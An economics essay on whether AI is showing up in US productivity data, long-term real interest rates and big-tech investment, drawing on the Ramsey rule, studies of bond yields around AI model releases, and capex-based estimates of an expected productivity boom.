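Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by 2.1 percent in 2025, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures reported in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. That is well below Brynjolfsson's estimate of 2.7 percent. Labour productivity grew faster than total factor productivity, which rose by 0.8 percent, mostly because workers had more capital and more skills.

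Quarterly figures for growth in output per hour vary too much to reveal a trend. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the annual rate at 5.2 percent for the third quarter of 2025 and 1.8 percent for the fourth. An annual rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so output per hour rose by about 1.3 percent during the third quarter itself.

Revisions also affect measured productivity growth. In the same release, the Bureau raised its estimate of average productivity growth since the current business cycle began in late 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. The increase came entirely from lower estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, not from higher output. This 0.2-point increase is several times what Acemoglu expects AI to add to annual TFP growth.

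Productivity growth picked up again in the third quarter of 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a first estimate of 3.6 percent at an annual rate. Manufacturing productivity rose only 0.3 percent, so the gains came from other industries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports a smaller increase of 2.1 percent since the third quarter of 2025, which matches the average for 2025.

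The Bureau then raised the quarterly rate to 4.9 percent, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). If earlier quarters are unchanged, this lifts productivity growth over the year to about 2.4 percent. GDP growth in the quarter also went up from an annual rate of 3.4 percent to 4.3 percent, while employers added an average of just 63,000 jobs a month. Reuters suggests that higher productivity could explain the weak hiring in a growing economy.

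Automation should produce fast growth with little hiring, and these figures are more encouraging for economists who expect large gains than any data Nordhaus had in 2015. But the figures would look the same if firms had stopped hiring for other reasons and were getting more out of their existing staff. One quarter of data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Even years of GDP growth at 4.3 percent would be within the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas expect without explosive growth.

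## What interest rates and investment say about expected growth

National accounts record growth only after it has happened. Financial markets could give an earlier signal, because the price of a bond that pays out in 30 years depends on what people expect those years to be like. Investment also reflects expectations, since a firm that builds a data centre this year must expect to sell the centre's services later.

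### Why people who expect riches save less

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the long-term real interest rate, the rate after inflation, is the best price to watch. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have little reason to save for then, and some will want to borrow against their future wealth. Interest rates must then rise until enough people are willing to lend. People who fear that AI will wipe out humanity also have little reason to save, so that fear should raise rates too.

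The textbook formula, known as the Ramsey rule, is

$$r = \rho + \frac{g}{\sigma}$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate, $g$ is the expected growth of consumption per person, and $\rho$ measures impatience, including the risk of not being alive to spend the money. This $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between consumption now and consumption later. When $\sigma$ is low, people strongly prefer steady consumption, and rates respond more to growth.

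Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1 as a benchmark. Expected growth of 2 percent then implies a real interest rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 15 percent implies 16 percent. Even with σ at 2, the top of the usual range, 15 percent growth implies a rate of 8.5 percent.

Share prices are harder to interpret. The ratio of a share's price to its dividend is roughly $1/(r-g)$. When σ is one, $r-g$ equals ρ, so faster growth leaves the ratio unchanged. When σ is below one, faster growth lowers the ratio. The company that builds the decisive AI system also may not be listed on a stock market, and human extinction would make every share worthless.

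Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates by comparing real rates with professional forecasters' ten-year growth forecasts, using data from up to 89 countries. When a country's growth forecast rose by one percentage point, its real rate rose by about half a point on average. If that held for much larger changes, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 15 percent would add about 7 points to real rates.

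That is a long extrapolation, because the main tests exclude any change in the growth forecast of more than half a percentage point between surveys. Growth forecasts explain at most 27 percent of the variation in real rates, and less than 10 percent in most of the tests. The tests are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### What a low interest rate rules out

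In the 2023 blog post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They wrote that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong.

Real rates have risen since 2020, but are nowhere near 16 percent. The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US Treasury bonds was 2.7 percent in May 2026. Wachter and Wachter (2026) use this figure in their calculations in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. In August, Klein (2026) judged in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* that real rates were still too low to be consistent with even a lasting productivity boom like that of the 1990s, when output per hour grew by 3.6 percent a year.

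A yield of 2.7 percent is close to what the Ramsey rule gives for ordinary growth, but it rules out less than it seems to. Suppose that growth will either stay at 2 percent for 30 years or jump to 15 percent after the first ten. At the benchmark values, the promise of a dollar in 30 years is worth 41 cents today in the ordinary future and 3 cents in the explosive one, when everyone will be rich and an extra dollar will hardly matter. The bond's price is an average of the two, so the ordinary future dominates it unless investors are nearly sure of the other:

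| Probability of the explosive future | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 90% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

Bond yields are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth. But they don't reliably show whether investors ignore the possibility or give it a one-in-five chance, the odds in Moll and MacAskill's bet. Yields in those two cases would differ by only 0.7 percentage points, which other influences on interest rates can easily hide.

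Another possibility is that few investors hold such beliefs. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discusses why Silicon Valley's growth expectations have not yet shown up in interest rates. Anyone who shares those expectations has a strong incentive to bet against long-term bonds. If the real yield on a bond with a single payment in 30 years rose from 2.7 to 5 percent, its price would fall by almost half. But investors who make this bet could wait a long time and take large losses before it pays off, so a convinced minority might not move such a large market.

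Another objection, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that growth is "not really one thing". Chow and colleagues concede that rates might not rise if AI created new goods that kept an extra dollar valuable however rich people became. Rates also might not rise if people cared only about their income relative to their neighbours'.

### Why real rates rose after 2020

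Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tested whether the rise in interest rates since 2020 is an early sign of faster growth. They used four estimates of the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. From their lows in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025, the estimates rose by an average of 1.16 percentage points.

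If expectations about AI caused the rise in the natural rate, the rate should have gone up when investors learned something new about AI. Christensen and Rudebusch added up the rate's changes in the three days around each of 26 release dates for major AI models, and found that it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, depending on the estimate.

Government borrowing is the other popular explanation. Projected federal debt rose by about 20 percent of GDP over the period, but only a fifth of the rise in the natural rate occurred in the days around 52 pieces of budget news. Interest rates fell around Federal Reserve meetings. Most of the increase remains unexplained, so it is weak evidence for any theory of AI and growth. Investors may learn about AI gradually, through company results and their own use of it, which a study of release dates would miss.

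### Why yields fall when AI models come out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies bond yields over longer periods around AI model releases. In the July 2026 version, which covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025, long-term yields fall by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stay lower for about six weeks.

To check whether chance could explain this, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and compared the changes in yields. Over 15 trading days on either side of a release, a result as extreme as the real one would come up by chance about 4 percent of the time, after allowing for the number of bonds tested. Over 30 days, the figure was 13 percent, so the longer-lasting effect is less certain.

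They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website where people predict when general AI will arrive. The median forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the first 17. This makes it less likely that the fall was a coincidence, but it also makes the fall harder to explain, since signs of faster AI progress should have raised yields.

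In the simplest model, where one typical household stands for everyone, each release would have lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases that comes to 1.5 points, most of the growth rate people normally expect. Investors could instead have come to see extinction, or a world without scarcity, as less likely. But that alone wouldn't explain why the relative price of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds also moved, since both would be equally worthless in either world.

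Andrews and Farboodi find those belief changes surprisingly large and consider other explanations, in which yields can fall while growth expectations rise:

- **The gains go to a few owners.** The $g$ in the Ramsey rule belongs to the people who buy bonds. If they expect AI to erode their wages while shareholders get rich, they save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.
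- **The rich save more of what they get.** If AI makes wealthy households wealthier, they put much of the gain into safe assets, which pushes yields down.
- **Government debt becomes safer.** Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that falling yields need not mean lower growth expectations. Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make the debt easier to repay.

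The evidence for the last explanation is thin, because the price of insurance against a US government default barely moved around the releases. The first two explanations also have a problem, because share prices should have jumped if good AI news enriched shareholders, but neither the S&P 500 nor the chipmaker Nvidia showed a clear pattern.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run, according to Andrews and Farboodi. One possible explanation is that investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely.

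Central bankers also disagree about which way AI will push interest rates. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve expects AI to raise the natural rate, because firms will want to invest more and households will save less. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, thinks AI will hold down costs and prices, which would allow lower rates.

### What technology firms must expect

Wachter and Wachter start from spending instead of bond prices. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. The forecast for 2026 is $755 billion, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. They ask how much more productive AI capital must have become for this spending to break even.

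In their model, a firm's best capital stock rises in proportion to productivity. They assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year, so if the $155 billion in 2022 just replaced what wore out, the firms owned $620 billion of it. Let $x$ be the factor by which productivity rises. Between 2024 and 2027 the firms must replace a quarter of the old stock, expand it to $x$ times its former size, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of three years. Their spending over the four years comes to $2,452 billion, which gives

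$$620 \times \big(0.25 + (x - 1) + 0.75x\big) = 2{,}452$$

and $x$ is about 2.7. The 2027 figure is the least certain, but it isn't decisive. If spending stayed at its 2026 level, $x$ would still be 2.4.

A 2.7-fold boom in AI has a modest effect on the whole economy, because the AI sector produced only about 3 percent of output beforehand. It adds roughly 5 percent to GDP by 2030. To get larger numbers, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030:

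| Further booms | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | Extra growth per year, 2024–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 0.8 points |
| One | 50% | 20% | 2.8 points |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 8.3 points |

Only the first row follows from investment. Wachter and Wachter chose 50 percent because it represents maximum uncertainty, and they cite forecasts by Amodei and Elon Musk as signs that the industry expects more booms. Still, the figure in the first row alone is several times what Acemoglu expects over a decade.

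The estimate for the years after 2030 comes from the stock market. Dividends on the S&P 500 were 1.06 percent of share prices in May 2026. If investors require a real return of about 8 percent, dividends must grow by about 7 percent a year, which corresponds to a 4 percent chance of an AI boom each year. This is the weakest step. The 8 percent includes an assumed 5 points of compensation for risk, and with 3 points the implied growth would be 4.6 percent. Dividends also leave out the cash companies return by buying back their own shares, so the implied growth is probably lower still.

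The investment itself may be a mistake. Telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than customers turned out to need, and *Progress and peril* (2026), the annual report of the Bank for International Settlements, lists the sustainability of AI investment among the dangers to the world economy. Firms may also be competing for a market that only one or two of them can win, in which case their plans can't all pay off. When Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation as if each firm expected to be the sole survivor, each must still expect a boom to justify its investment, ranging from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle.

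### Whether bonds and investment agree

Technology firms are spending as if a boom has begun, yet long-term real interest rates are close to what ordinary growth would produce. Wachter and Wachter show that the two can fit together. With long-run growth of about 7 percent, the Ramsey rule would give a real rate of 8 percent. In their model, the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point because growth comes in rare, large jumps. No jump occurs in 96 years out of 100, so people keep saving for the ordinary years. Faster growth would also shrink government debt relative to GDP, which they estimate could lower the yield investors see by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

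Bond yields and investment are therefore both compatible with a productivity gain well above Acemoglu's estimate and some chance of a much larger one. Neither suggests that investors or technology firms as a group are counting on growth of 15 or 20 percent a year. Yields tend to fall around model releases, though the same news should justify more investment in data centres. If they fall because bond buyers expect the gains to go to other people, low interest rates are weaker evidence against explosive growth than Chow and colleagues supposed.
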